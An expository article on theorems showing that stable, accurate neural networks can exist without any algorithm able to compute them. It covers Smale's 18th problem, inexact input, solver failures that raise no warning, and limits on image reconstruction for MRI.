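# Stable neural networks that exist but cannot be computed, and what this means for certifying AI systems

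## What it means for a network to exist, to be stable and to be computed

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the search for values that make the function perform a task. Since the late 1980s, mathematicians have proved that suitable values exist for many tasks. Other theorems, most of them much newer, show that for certain tasks no procedure can reliably find such values, even though a network with those values would be both accurate and insensitive to small changes in its input. The two kinds of theorem are compatible, but explaining why requires careful definitions.

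### Networks and training

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron takes a list of numbers x, computes a weighted sum w·x, adds a constant b (the bias) and applies a fixed activation function σ, so its output is σ(w·x + b). Much of this research concentrates on a popular activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ρ(t) = max(t, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a feedforward network, the neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input only from the layer before it. The last layer applies no activation function. In their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) use "architecture" to mean the activation function, the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, and "parameters" to mean the weights and biases. Engineers usually fix the architecture first, and training then changes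 only the parameters.

Here is a task small enough to check by hand. An input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂). It belongs to class 1 if x₁ is larger than one half and to class 0 otherwise. Four examples are available for training, and in all four the second number happens to give the answer away as well: it is 0.01 for class 1 and 0 for class 0. Consider two ReLU networks,

A(x) = ρ(100·x₂)

B(x) = ρ(2·x₁ − 0.5) − ρ(2·x₁ − 1.5)

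where an output above one half counts as class 1. The table lists their outputs on the four examples, next to those of a network whose parameters are all zero. In the last row, the second number of one example has changed from 0.01 to 0.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Correct class | A | B | Zero network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.75, 0.01) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
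| (1, 0.01) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.75, 0), altered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Training uses a cost function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers over the training data. A common choice is the average squared difference. The training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, finds the direction to move each parameter to lower the cost, moves them all a little, and repeats. On the four examples, the zero network has cost 0.5, while A and B both have cost 0. Any cost function that is zero exactly when the outputs match the answers will give A and B the same cost. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) include the usual cost functions in this class in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*.

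### Accurate and stable at once

Accuracy is how close a network's outputs are to the correct answers, by a stated measure and on stated inputs. Both A and B are perfectly accurate on the four examples. Stability, also called robustness, means that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output or, for a classifier, no change in the predicted class. The altered row of the table shows that B is stable and A is not.

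The change from 0.01 to 0 is an adversarial perturbation of A, a small change to the input chosen to make a network make a mistake. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and Petersen and Zech define it by three conditions. It must lie within a given distance δ of the original. A human judge, modelled as a "ground-truth classifier", must put both inputs in the same class. The network must classify the original correctly and the altered input incorrectly. In their example, a network recognises a photograph of a panda but outputs "wombat" when almost invisible noise is added.

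In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) use a thought experiment to illustrate how a classifier comes to resemble A. A person in a foreign country has to learn the local word for "fire truck" from pictures. Every picture with a fire truck also has a small blue line, and no other picture does. If the person concludes that the word means "blue line", they will pass any test whose pictures are marked the same way, but fail once somebody removes the line. Thesing and colleagues call the blue line a false structure and conjecture that training in deep learning generally leads to such structures. They add that no standard mathematical proof could settle the conjecture, which they compare to a postulate in physics.

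It is easy to make a network stable or accurate, but hard to make it both. The zero network is perfectly stable because it outputs 0 for every input, but it misclassifies about half of the examples. Accuracy without stability is also easy to achieve here, as A shows. An accurate classifier cannot be stable everywhere, because the correct class changes at x₁ = 0.5 and its answer must change there too. Bastounis and colleagues therefore consider only data whose points lie at least 2δ apart and whose correct label stays the same within a distance δ of each point, so that any instability is due to the network rather than the task.

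For finite data of this sort, stable and accurate networks exist. Petersen and Zech prove that for any m labelled points with both classes present, there is a ReLU network that classifies all of them correctly and has no adversarial example closer to any of them than half the smallest distance between two points of opposite class. No larger distance is possible, because the regions around the closest two points of opposite class would overlap. In the example the bound is about 0.25, and B attains it. The theorem covers only the surroundings of the m points and gives no guarantee about new inputs. The width of the network it describes also grows with m.

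### What the universal approximation theorem leaves open

The best-known existence result about networks is the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function f, any closed and bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network with a single hidden layer (one layer of neurons between input and output) whose output differs from f by less than ε everywhere in the region. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989 for sigmoidal activation functions, which are S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) contains a textbook treatment. A later, more general version holds for a continuous activation function if and only if that function is not a polynomial, so it covers ReLU.

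Cybenko's proof assumes that some continuous function stays a positive distance away from every network and derives a contradiction, without producing any weights or biases. Other proofs are more explicit. In *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks*, Chong (2020) shows that on the order of ε⁻ⁿ neurons are enough for n inputs and error ε. For ε = 0.1, that is about ten billion neurons with ten inputs, and a number with about a thousand digits for a tiny image of a thousand pixels. This is an upper limit for the worst continuous functions, and a particular f may need far fewer.

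Explicit proofs still assume that the value of f is available at every point, whereas a training algorithm has its values at only finitely many points, often rounded. If someone already has an algorithm for f, however, they can turn it into a network by writing it as a circuit of elementary operations and replacing each operation with a small ReLU network that performs it. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) develops this translation in detail. But people mostly train networks for tasks where they have no such algorithm.

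### What an algorithm is

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out without judgement. Alan Turing made this idea precise in 1936 with an imaginary device, the Turing machine. It has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol, and moves to a neighbouring cell or halts. The machine solves a problem if it halts with a correct answer for every permitted input. When the answers are real numbers, an approximation is enough. A problem is computable to accuracy ε if a single algorithm outputs an answer within ε of a correct one for every permitted input.

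The words "every permitted input" matter because computability is trivial for a single set of training data. Some program prints the parameters of a good network to as many digits as needed, even if nobody knows which program that is. Theorems about networks that no algorithm can find therefore always concern a single algorithm that would have to work for a whole class of data sets.

Turing's work also contains the first clear separation of existence from computability. The usual illustration is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. A correct answer always exists, because the program either stops or it doesn't. Suppose some algorithm H always found it. One could then write a program D that takes a program P and uses H to determine whether P stops when given its own text. D loops forever if P stops, and stops if P doesn't. Given its own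 text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

In some areas of mathematics, though, a proof that something exists does lead to an algorithm for finding it. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of polynomial equations with integer coefficients. If the standard axioms of set theory can prove, for every equation in a collection, either that an integer solution exists or that none does, then an algorithm can search through all possible proofs until it finds one that settles a given equation. If a solution exists, the algorithm then tries integers until it finds one. (This assumes that the axioms prove only true statements about integers.) It was an open question whether networks behave like these equations, and Bastounis and colleagues showed that for a class of training problems they do not.

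The result extends to randomised algorithms, which make random choices as they run and so can give different outputs on the same data. Without this extension it would be of little practical interest, because most training is randomised. Both the initial parameters and the order in which the algorithm works through the data are random. The proof shows that no randomised algorithm succeeds with probability greater than 1/2 on every data set in the class. The threshold of 1/2 is natural because a coin toss answers a yes-or-no question correctly half of the time. An algorithm that is right with probability 0.6 on every input is already useful, since a majority vote over 101 independent runs is right about 98 percent of the time.

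### Smale's 18th problem

Much of this research is labelled "Smale's 18th problem". In the 1990s Vladimir Arnold, on behalf of the International Mathematical Union, asked a number of mathematicians to describe great problems for the next century. Smale (1998) listed eighteen in *Mathematical Problems for the Next Century*, the last of which was: "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" Problem 15, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, was a precise question, and OpenAI announced a resolution of it in 2026. The 18th is not a precise question. Smale wanted mathematical models of intelligence and expected that several would be needed.

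Smale was more definite about computation. He recommended both the Turing machine and a machine that handles real numbers as single objects, now known as the BSS machine after Blum, Shub and Smale. He wrote that algorithms that work only in exact arithmetic "can offer only limited understanding", and he asked for models with approximate inputs, rounding errors, randomness and a limit on running time. This request comes close to describing the setting of the later theorems. Thesing and colleagues presented their conjecture as part of Smale's problem in 2019, and Bastounis and colleagues did the same with their theorems. The problem also appears in the full title of *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022), which proves a result of this type for image reconstruction. Anders Hansen, of Cambridge, is a co-author of all three papers.

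A University of Cambridge news article, *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI*, traces the 2022 result back to Turing and to Kurt Gödel, who showed that some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor refuted. The comparison with Turing is apt, but the one with Gödel needs more care because the networks provably exist and only a way to compute them is missing. Smale was sceptical of arguments that use Gödel's theorem to infer limits on any kind of intelligence.

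### Four questions, and two meanings of a certificate

Claims about whether AI "can be made robust" often run together four separate questions:

1. Does a network exist that is accurate and stable for the task?
2. Can any algorithm find such a network, for every data set in the class?
3. Do the training methods in use find one?
4. Given one finished network, can anybody check that it is accurate or stable?

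If the methods in use reliably find good networks, then an algorithm exists, and so do the networks. But good networks can exist without any algorithm that computes them, and such an algorithm can exist even if the methods in use don't reliably find the networks. Colbrook's slides *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* also list an intermediate case among the things that can go wrong, in which an algorithm exists but needs far too many samples to be workable.

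Checking a solution can be easy even when finding one is hopeless. For example, anyone can check a proposed integer solution of a polynomial equation by substituting the numbers, but no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether an integer solution exists. In *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025) apply this idea to networks that solve differential equations. They measure the error of the trained network itself, because theorems about ideal networks do not carry over to it.

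A successful stability check yields a robustness certificate, a proof that one particular network keeps its answer for every input in a stated region. A simple method uses the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the output lies a distance s from the decision threshold and the constant is C, no change smaller than s/C can alter the predicted class. At each of the four training examples above, s is 0.5 for both networks. The constant is 2 for B and 100 for A, so B is certified for all changes below 0.25 and A only for changes below 0.005.

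Certification, unlike a robustness certificate, is an official or third-party approval that a product meets a legal or technical requirement. When the European Commission outlined its AI law in April 2021, it wanted high-risk systems to have a high level of robustness, security and accuracy before they went on the market, in a passage that Colbrook quotes. An authority might grant this approval based on tests and documents, without a robustness certificate. A robustness certificate is also no evidence that a network's answers are right, since even the zero network has one for every region of inputs and every size of change.

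## Why inexact data can put an existing network out of reach

The theorems about neural networks concern problems whose inputs are real numbers. An algorithm can read only finitely many digits of each input, and for some problems no fixed number of digits is enough to determine the answer even roughly. This difficulty differs from that of the halting problem, which is unsolvable even though its input, the text of a program, is exact. A problem with two unknowns and no neural network shows how inexact inputs cause this difficulty.

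### A problem with two unknowns

Given two positive numbers a₁ and a₂, the task is to find x₁ and x₂ that

minimise |x₁| + |x₂| subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1.

The best way to satisfy the constraint is to use only the variable with the larger coefficient. If a = (1, 1+h) for a small positive h, the only solution is (0, 1/(1+h)), which is close to (0, 1). If a = (1+h, 1), the only solution is (1/(1+h), 0), which is close to (1, 0). If a = (1, 1), every point on the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a solution. So a solution always exists, and anyone who knows a₁ and a₂ exactly can compute a solution with one comparison and one division.

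Now suppose that an algorithm can read a₁ and a₂ to as many binary places as it requests, but never exactly. On the input (1, 1), every reading may come back as exactly 1. The algorithm has to halt, so it reads no further than some place, say the tenth. Let h = 2⁻¹⁰, which is about 0.001. The number 1 is also a correct reading of 1+h to within 2⁻¹⁰, so the algorithm may receive the same readings on (1+h, 1) and on (1, 1+h) as on (1, 1). It then takes the same steps and outputs the same point. But the solutions for (1+h, 1) and (1, 1+h) are about 1.41 apart, so any single point is at least about 0.7 away from one of them. An algorithm that reads a thousand places before halting fails in the same way, with h = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

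Letting the algorithm make random choices doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it tosses coins as it runs and always halts. For a large enough k, it will almost certainly halt on (1, 1) before it has read more than k places. With h = 2⁻ᵏ, the same coin tosses then give the same output on (1+h, 1) and on (1, 1+h). No output is within 0.7 of both solutions, so, up to a negligible amount, the probabilities of success on the two inputs add up to at most 1 and at least one of them is at most 1/2. Picking a variable by coin toss and using only that one succeeds with probability 1/2 on each input. A majority vote over repeated runs doesn't improve a success probability of 1/2.

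### Inexact input and the breakdown epsilon

*The Extended Smale's 9th Problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) builds a general theory on this kind of argument. Smale's 9th problem is to find a fast algorithm over the real numbers that decides whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution and, if so, produces one. The extended version adds inexact input, randomised algorithms and several optimisation problems, including linear programming (minimising a linear cost under linear constraints) and basis pursuit. The problem above is the smallest interesting case of basis pursuit.

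In this theory, a computational problem has four parts: a set Ω of inputs, a list of real numbers f₁(ι), f₂(ι), … that describe each input ι, a space of possible answers with a distance, and a solution map Ξ that assigns to each ι its set of correct answers Ξ(ι). In the example, ι is the pair (a₁, a₂), and Ξ(1, 1) is the whole segment. Inexact input means that the algorithm gets its numbers from an oracle, a device that responds to a request (j, n) with a binary fraction fⱼ,ₙ satisfying

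|fⱼ,ₙ − fⱼ(ι)| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ.

The algorithm has to work with every oracle that keeps to this bound. The error of its output Γ(ι) is the distance to the nearest correct answer, so an input with many solutions is easier. The breakdown epsilon is

ε_B = sup{ε ≥ 0 : for every algorithm Γ there is an input ι in Ω with dist(Γ(ι), Ξ(ι)) > ε}.

The class that contains (1, 1) and all pairs (1+h, 1) and (1, 1+h) with 0 < h ≤ 1 has a breakdown epsilon of exactly √2/2, or about 0.707. By the argument above, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error, and if an algorithm outputs (½, ½) for every input, its error never exceeds √2/2. For randomised algorithms, the breakdown epsilon depends on a probability p and is the largest ε such that every randomised algorithm has, on some input, a probability above p of an error larger than ε.

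For linear programming, basis pursuit and related problems, Bastounis and colleagues prove that for every K there is a class of inputs on which no algorithm always computes K correct digits, though computing fewer may be possible. No randomised algorithm computes K correct digits with probability above 1/2 on every input in that class.

### Why the tie must belong to the class

The impossibility depends on including the pair (1, 1), even though almost any sensible output is correct there. Without that pair, an algorithm could keep reading digits and would eventually find which coefficient is larger. Its running time would still have no limit, because h can be arbitrarily small. Bastounis and colleagues describe this situation with the weak breakdown epsilon, the largest ε such that, for any limit M on reading, every algorithm has an input on which it either misses accuracy ε or exceeds M.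 If the coefficients always differ by at least a millionth, this weaker barrier also disappears, because 21 binary places are always enough to tell which is larger.

The tie matters because the algorithm must halt there too, after reading a fixed number of digits. An algorithm that may run forever with some probability can do a little better. Suppose it picks one of three strategies with equal probability: use only x₁, use only x₂, or keep reading digits until it is clear which coefficient is larger. Two of the strategies succeed on each of the three kinds of input, so the algorithm is right with probability 2/3. Bastounis and colleagues prove that 2/3 is the best possible in this setting for their classes of linear programs and similar problems.

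### Why more computing power does not help

The argument assumes that an algorithm reads finitely many digits, but puts no limit on what it does with them. Bastounis and colleagues therefore prove their results for "general algorithms", a class that covers any procedure whose output depends on finitely many readings, including Turing machines and exact real-number machines. A machine that could solve the halting problem would fail too, because it would also halt on (1, 1) after reading finitely many digits. In their paper on classification, they add that even a device that supplies a near-optimal solution for every approximate reading would not help. For the reading (1, 1), such a device can return only one point, and that point is wrong for one of the neighbouring inputs. The barrier therefore does not come from local minima, where gradient descent can get stuck.

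The hard problems also lack the usual sign of numerical trouble, a large condition number. Condition numbers compare the change in a solution with the change in the input. In the hard classes for linear programming and basis pursuit, the condition number is at most 179 for the solution map and at most 3.2 for the matrix AA*, where A is the constraint matrix. The solution map's condition number can stay small because it compares the new solution with the *nearest* old one. In the two-unknown problem, the segment of solutions at (1, 1) has some points close to (1, 0) and others close to (0, 1).

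### Failing without a warning

Failing software does less damage if it reports the failure. Bastounis and colleagues tested whether linprog, MATLAB's linear-programming routine, does so by giving it almost the same problem: minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1−δ)x₂ = 1, with neither variable negative. For every δ between 0 and 1, the solution is (1, 0). With δ = 2⁻²⁴, two of the routine's three methods had no error, and the third was off by less than a ten-millionth. With δ = 2⁻²⁶, the same two methods, one of them the default, returned a point 1.4 away from the solution, at the wrong end of the segment. In every run, all three methods set their "exit flag" to the value for success.

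Inexact data did not force these errors, because a computer can store 1 − 2⁻²⁶ exactly and comparing the two coefficients would have given the solution. The more likely cause is the routine's default settings, since the objective value at the wrong point is only about 0.000000015 higher than at the right one. Stricter settings can take much more computing time. MATLAB's routine for the lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with few non-zero entries, was off by 0.68 on a similar test with δ = 2⁻⁷, again without a warning. With the strictest tolerance and a much higher limit on iterations, it solved the case δ = 2⁻¹⁵ in 23 minutes, but for δ = 2⁻²⁰ it had returned no result after 12 hours.

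A better exit flag is not always possible. For any required number of digits, Bastounis and colleagues construct a class of inputs on which no algorithm can tell whether a given solver has succeeded, and no randomised algorithm can do so with probability above 1/2 on every input. The result assumes that the solver's outputs lie close to possible solutions, since a wrong output might otherwise be obvious. It holds even if the algorithm checking the solver also receives a point very close to a true solution.

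The two-unknown problem shows why a checker can fail even when it is given a true solution. Suppose the solver outputs (0, 1), the checker receives (1, 0) as a true solution, and both coefficients equal 1 to every decimal place read so far. The solver's answer is also correct if the coefficients are exactly equal, but it is completely wrong if a₁ is even slightly larger. The checker has to halt when they are equal, after reading finitely many digits, so it gives the same verdict when a₁ is larger by an amount too small to show in those digits. It can still confirm that the cost of (0, 1) is within a millionth of the minimum, because the minimum cost is 1 divided by the larger coefficient, which barely changes when a₁ changes by a tiny amount.

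### The theorem for classifiers

Theorem 3.4 of Bastounis and colleagues applies the same method to the training of neural networks. It provides an uncountable collection of classification functions f, which assign a label of 0 or 1 to inputs with two or more coordinates. Choose any f in the collection, then a ReLU network architecture with hidden layers of N₁, …, N_{L−1} neurons, and a number of training points

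r ≥ 3(N₁+1)(N₂+1)···(N_{L−1}+1).

Choose also a tolerance ε > 0, a number ε̂ between 0 and ½, and a cost function for which a cost of at most ε means that every output is within ε̂ of its label. Finally, choose any randomised algorithm Γ and any probability p < ½. Then there are uncountably many training sets T = {x¹, …, xʳ} for which a network φ with a cost within ε of the minimum exists, and yet

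P( ‖Γ(T) − (φ(x¹), …, φ(xʳ))‖ ≥ 1/4 − 3ε̂/4 ) > p.

For small ε̂, the error is about 1/4. The algorithm reads the training points through an oracle. It only has to produce r numbers close to the outputs of some near-optimal network on the training points, not the network's weights.

The training sets are chosen last, so they depend on the algorithm, and a different algorithm may handle them well. The lower bound on r grows rapidly with depth, from 303 training points for one hidden layer of 100 neurons to about 3 × 10²⁰ for ten such layers.

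The proof uses a row of points whose first coordinates are, in the simplest case, 2/3, 2/5, 2/7, and so on. Their labels alternate between 0 and 1 and depend only on the first coordinate. The second coordinate is 0 for points labelled 0 and δ for points labelled 1. If δ is positive, a network can match every label by outputting the second coordinate divided by δ. If δ is zero, all the points lie on one line. Along a line, a ReLU network of fixed size has a limited number of straight pieces, too few to go up and down r times, so at least one of its outputs is off by at least ½. The outputs of near-optimal networks for δ = 0 and for tiny positive δ therefore differ by at least ½ − ε̂ at some point. No finite reading of the data can distinguish δ = 0 from every tiny positive δ, so no algorithm can avoid an error of half this gap. In this problem, the limit of ½ also holds for algorithms that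 may run forever, because the answer at δ = 0 is far from the answers for positive δ.

An algorithm fails here if it doesn't match the outputs of the best available network, even if it classifies every point correctly. The labels are the same for every δ, so an algorithm that outputs the correct labels succeeds when δ is positive. It fails when δ is zero, because no network of the chosen size can produce those labels. The best network is therefore inaccurate when δ is zero. When δ is positive but tiny, any accurate network of this size depends on the second coordinate, like classifier A in the earlier example, so a change of δ can change its output. Theorem 3.4 alone therefore doesn't give an example of a stable and accurate network that no algorithm can find. A companion result, Theorem 2.2, shows that stable and accurate networks exist for such data, but those networks are larger.

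### Is the worst case a fair test?

The worst case is the right test for someone who wants a guarantee that a training algorithm works on every data set of some kind, because one bad data set would refute that guarantee. The theorem is a weak forecast of what usually happens, because the uncountably many training sets constructed in its proof have a very special form, in which each point's second coordinate is either 0 or the same δ. Points drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have that form with probability zero.

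Bastounis and colleagues argue that such failures are not rare in practice. They tested standard software on problems with a single equation and N random coefficients, running 1,200 trials for each N. For uniformly distributed coefficients, the share of answers correct to two digits fell towards zero as N grew. Near-ties do become common as N grows, because the largest two of N numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 differ by only 1/(N+1) on average. But exact ties have probability zero, and picking the largest coefficient solves the problem, so the experiment is evidence about the software rather than about what algorithms can do.

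The same paper includes an example of a problem that is non-computable as a class but easy in all the instances that anyone cares about. Kepler's conjecture, from 1611, concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The computer-assisted proof led by Thomas Hales relied on answering more than fifty thousand yes-or-no questions about linear programs with inexact data. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can answer all questions of this type, but Hales's proof succeeded because the inequality held by a clear margin in every case it needed.

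### Does the network matter?

The general method works for any problem, with or without networks, in which inputs that are arbitrarily close together have answers that are far apart. Theorem 3.4 depends on the network having a fixed size. If the network could grow with the number of training points, it could fit the alternating labels using the first coordinate alone, both for δ = 0 and for positive δ, so the answers would no longer jump and the impossibility result would not hold.

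A second objection is that a trained network only needs a low cost and does not have to be close to a particular minimiser. This objection holds for the two-unknown problem, where both ends of the segment have almost the same cost. It is weaker against Theorem 3.4, where the lowest achievable cost also jumps, from zero for positive δ to at least ε for δ = 0.

Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023), in *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization*, connect basis pursuit to a very simple network. For an input a, the network outputs ψ₁a₁ + ψ₂a₂ + …, where each ψᵢ is a difference of two powers, such as uᵢ² − vᵢ², and training adjusts the u's and v's. They study gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, started with every parameter equal to a small number α. As α shrinks, the trained ψ approaches a solution of the basis pursuit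 problem defined by the training data. They also prove that no error bound of the form they derive can hold with the same constants for all data, because an algorithm could use such a bound to do what the earlier theorem proves impossible.

The two-unknown problem shows how bad the dependence on the data can be. If this network, with squares, is trained on the single input (1, 1+2⁻¹⁰) and the target 1, the solution has ψ₁ = 0. But solving the flow equations shows that α must be about 10⁻¹⁰²⁵ before ψ₁ falls to a hundredth of ψ₂. That is far below the smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic, which is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴.

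### Are stored numbers not exact?

The most basic objection is that computers hold training data as finite strings of digits, which are exact. Algorithms can solve linear programs with rational coefficients exactly, in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables and digits. The data in the proof of Theorem 3.4 would also no longer be an obstacle if they were given exactly, because an algorithm could distinguish δ = 0 from δ > 0 by checking whether the second coordinates are zero.

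Bastounis and colleagues reply that most software does not compute this way. Floating-point arithmetic, the standard way of handling real numbers on a computer, keeps a fixed number of binary digits, so it rounds even 1/3. Each operation can add another rounding error. Numerical analysts often study these errors by "backward error analysis", which typically shows that the computed result is the exact result for a slightly different input. A program that receives (1, 1) may in effect solve the problem for (1, 1+10⁻¹⁶), so inexact input is a natural model of floating-point computation. The paper on Smale's 9th problem adds that many important inputs are themselves irrational, such as the matrices of cosines used in medical imaging.

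The reply is convincing for floating-point software, but it doesn't cover every algorithm. A program can use exact fractions, or raise its precision when two numbers look equal, and rounding then no longer hides the difference between stored inputs. Whether the barrier still applies depends on what the numbers represent. If the task is to fit the stored file, the data are exact, and the barrier does not apply to an algorithm that computes exactly. If the file records measurements, and the task is to find the solution for the quantities measured, the data are inexact in a stronger sense than the theorems assume. The oracle in the theorems supplies further digits on request, but once a camera has recorded a brightness to eight bits, no further digits are available.

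## Image reconstruction: which accuracy can be computed, and under what conditions

Medical scanners produce data that are both incomplete and inexact. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records spatial frequencies, and software reconstructs the picture from them. According to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026), a complete MRI scan takes several hours, but patients usually spend only a few minutes in the scanner. Scanners save time by skipping many of the frequencies.

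The task is then to recover an image x, written as a list of N numbers, from m measurements

y = Ax + e,

where A is a known m × N matrix, m is smaller than N, and e is noise. This is an example of an inverse problem. Because there are fewer equations than unknowns, some nonzero vectors v satisfy Av = 0. These vectors, together with zero, form the null space (or kernel) of A, and adding one of them to an image leaves the measurements unchanged. Any reconstruction method therefore has to assume something about what images look like. Classical methods assume a simple mathematical structure, while neural networks acquire their assumptions from example images.

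### Three accuracies for one class of problems

The usual classical assumption is sparsity. A wavelet transform, for example, describes an image by averages and differences at several scales, and in most images nearly all of the differences are close to zero. So it makes sense to look for an x with few large entries that fits the measurements. Colbrook and colleagues study three standard versions of this search:

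(P1) minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ η

(P2) minimise λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂²

(P3) minimise λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x, ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length, and η and λ are fixed positive numbers. P1 is basis pursuit with an allowance for noise, P2 is the lasso, and P3 is the square-root lasso. In the slides, Colbrook gives two reasons for choosing these problems. They are well understood and widely used, so nobody can blame an impossibility result on a bizarre example, and people already use deep learning to solve them faster.

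An input to the training problem is a pair (A, S), where S is a finite list of measurement vectors. By Theorem 1, every such pair has a network that maps each y in S to an exact minimiser. This is easy to prove because the network only has to take the right value at finitely many points, and it can be constant in a small region around each of them.

Theorem 2 concerns algorithms that have to find such a network. For every K ≥ 3 and every L, there is an infinite class of pairs (A, S) for which all of the following hold:

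- **K digits:** No algorithm can guarantee a network whose error is at most 10⁻ᴷ on even one of the measurement vectors in S. No randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above 1/2.
- **K − 1 digits:** Some algorithm achieves this accuracy on all of S, but no algorithm can do so with a limited amount of data. For any limit M and any p below (N−m)/(N−m+1), even a randomised algorithm has a training set on which, with probability above p, it misses the accuracy or needs more than M items of data.
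- **K − 2 digits:** Some algorithm achieves this accuracy on all of S with only L items of data, and L can be 1.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the network. It therefore avoids an objection to the theorem for classifiers in the previous section, which depends on a fixed architecture.

The problem with two unknowns from that section shows how three thresholds can occur together. Suppose the right side of its constraint is a small number c instead of 1, so that a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = c. (P1 reduces to this problem when y = c + η.) When a₁ and a₂ are nearly equal, the two possible solutions are about 1.41c apart, and no single output is within 0.7c of both. Let K = 3, and let the class contain two kinds of inputs. For c = 0.005, the class includes the tie a₁ = a₂, so an algorithm can't guarantee an error below 0.0035, and three digits are impossible. For c = 0.05, the class excludes ties but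 allows the coefficients to be arbitrarily close. To get two digits for these inputs, the algorithm must find out which coefficient is larger. It will succeed if it keeps reading the coefficients, but no fixed amount of reading is enough for every input. For one digit, the algorithm can ignore the coefficients and output (0, 0), which is within 0.05 of every solution.

### What the training data contain

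Each item of training data consists of three approximations, (yₖ,ₙ, Aₙ, xₖ,ₙ). The vector yₖ,ₙ is within 2⁻ⁿ of the k-th measurement vector, Aₙ is within 2⁻ⁿ of the matrix A, and xₖ,ₙ is within 2⁻ⁿ of a minimiser for the approximate problem defined by Aₙ and yₖ,ₙ. There is an item for every k and every n. "More data" in Theorem 2 therefore means further approximations of the same measurement vectors, not scans of more patients.

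These solutions don't help, for the same reason that a device supplying solutions for approximate readings didn't help in the previous section. When the approximate coefficients are (1, 1), the data may list (0, c) as the solution, whichever true coefficient is larger. If the data instead contained approximations to the true minimisers, an algorithm could copy them into a network, and the barrier would no longer apply.

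Whether this is a fair model depends on the network's purpose. Someone who trains a network to imitate a solver will probably run the solver on a stored, rounded matrix, and so will get solutions to the approximate problem. But networks for MRI usually learn from pictures reconstructed from complete scans, which are not minimisers of P1, P2 or P3. Theorem 2 limits how well a network can learn to solve those three optimisation problems, which stand in for the real task, so it doesn't cover training on such pictures.

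### Well-conditioned problems with jumping solutions

Colbrook and colleagues call their class well-conditioned because the relevant condition numbers are at most 1. Solutions can still jump even with such condition numbers, and the two-unknown problem shows why.

One common condition number is that of AA*, the product of the matrix A and its conjugate transpose. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which AA* can stretch a vector. With two unknowns and one equation, AA* is the single number a₁² + a₂², so its condition number is 1 for all coefficients. The trouble comes from the null space of A, and this condition number gives no information about it.

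The condition number of the solution map stays small at the tie because it measures only the distance to the nearest old solution, as in the hard classes for linear programming. Away from the tie, it covers only changes too small to reach the tie, and the solution moves smoothly under those changes.

### An experiment with twenty unknowns

To illustrate Theorem 2, Colbrook and colleagues trained networks to solve P3 with λ = 1. They used a 19 × 20 matrix built from a discrete cosine transform and 8,000 training samples whose solutions have six nonzero entries. They compared LISTA (learned iterative shrinkage thresholding algorithm), a trainable version of a standard solver, with the FIRENET, their own design, described below. The table gives the distance from the network's output to the nearest true minimiser, for data with errors of at most 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻³⁰.

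| K | Error allowed for K digits | LISTA, 2⁻¹⁰ | LISTA, 2⁻³⁰ | FIRENET, 2⁻¹⁰ | FIRENET, 2⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2999690 | 0.3000000 | 0.2597827 | 0.2598052 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0030000 | 0.0030000 | 0.0025980 | 0.0025980 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 | 0.0000015 |

All the networks miss K digits but reach K − 1, and making the data a million times more precise doesn't help. The errors shrink as K grows because each K has its own class of inputs, designed to put the barrier at that digit. The experiment can't show that other methods would also fail, which is what the proof is for. An error of three millionths would also be invisible in a picture. The row for K = 1 matters more in practice, because it shows that the barrier can already affect the first digit. (Theorem 2 requires K ≥ 3 only so that K − 2 is at least 1.)

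### Details that the measurements barely register

Image reconstruction has another source of instability, which has nothing to do with algorithms. Suppose a method Ψ recovers two images x and x′ with an error of at most ε:

‖Ψ(Ax) − x‖ ≤ ε and ‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖ ≤ ε.

The triangle inequality then gives

‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − 2ε.

Suppose that x and x′ are far apart but their difference lies close to the null space, so that ‖A(x − x′)‖ < ε. Adding the small perturbation e = A(x′ − x) to the measurements of x turns them into the measurements of x′, so the method reconstructs the wrong image. If the images are a distance of 1 apart and ε is 0.01, a change of less than 0.01 in the measurements moves the reconstruction by at least 0.98. Colbrook and colleagues call a method "kernel aware" if it avoids this instability, and say that most deep learning methods do not enforce this.

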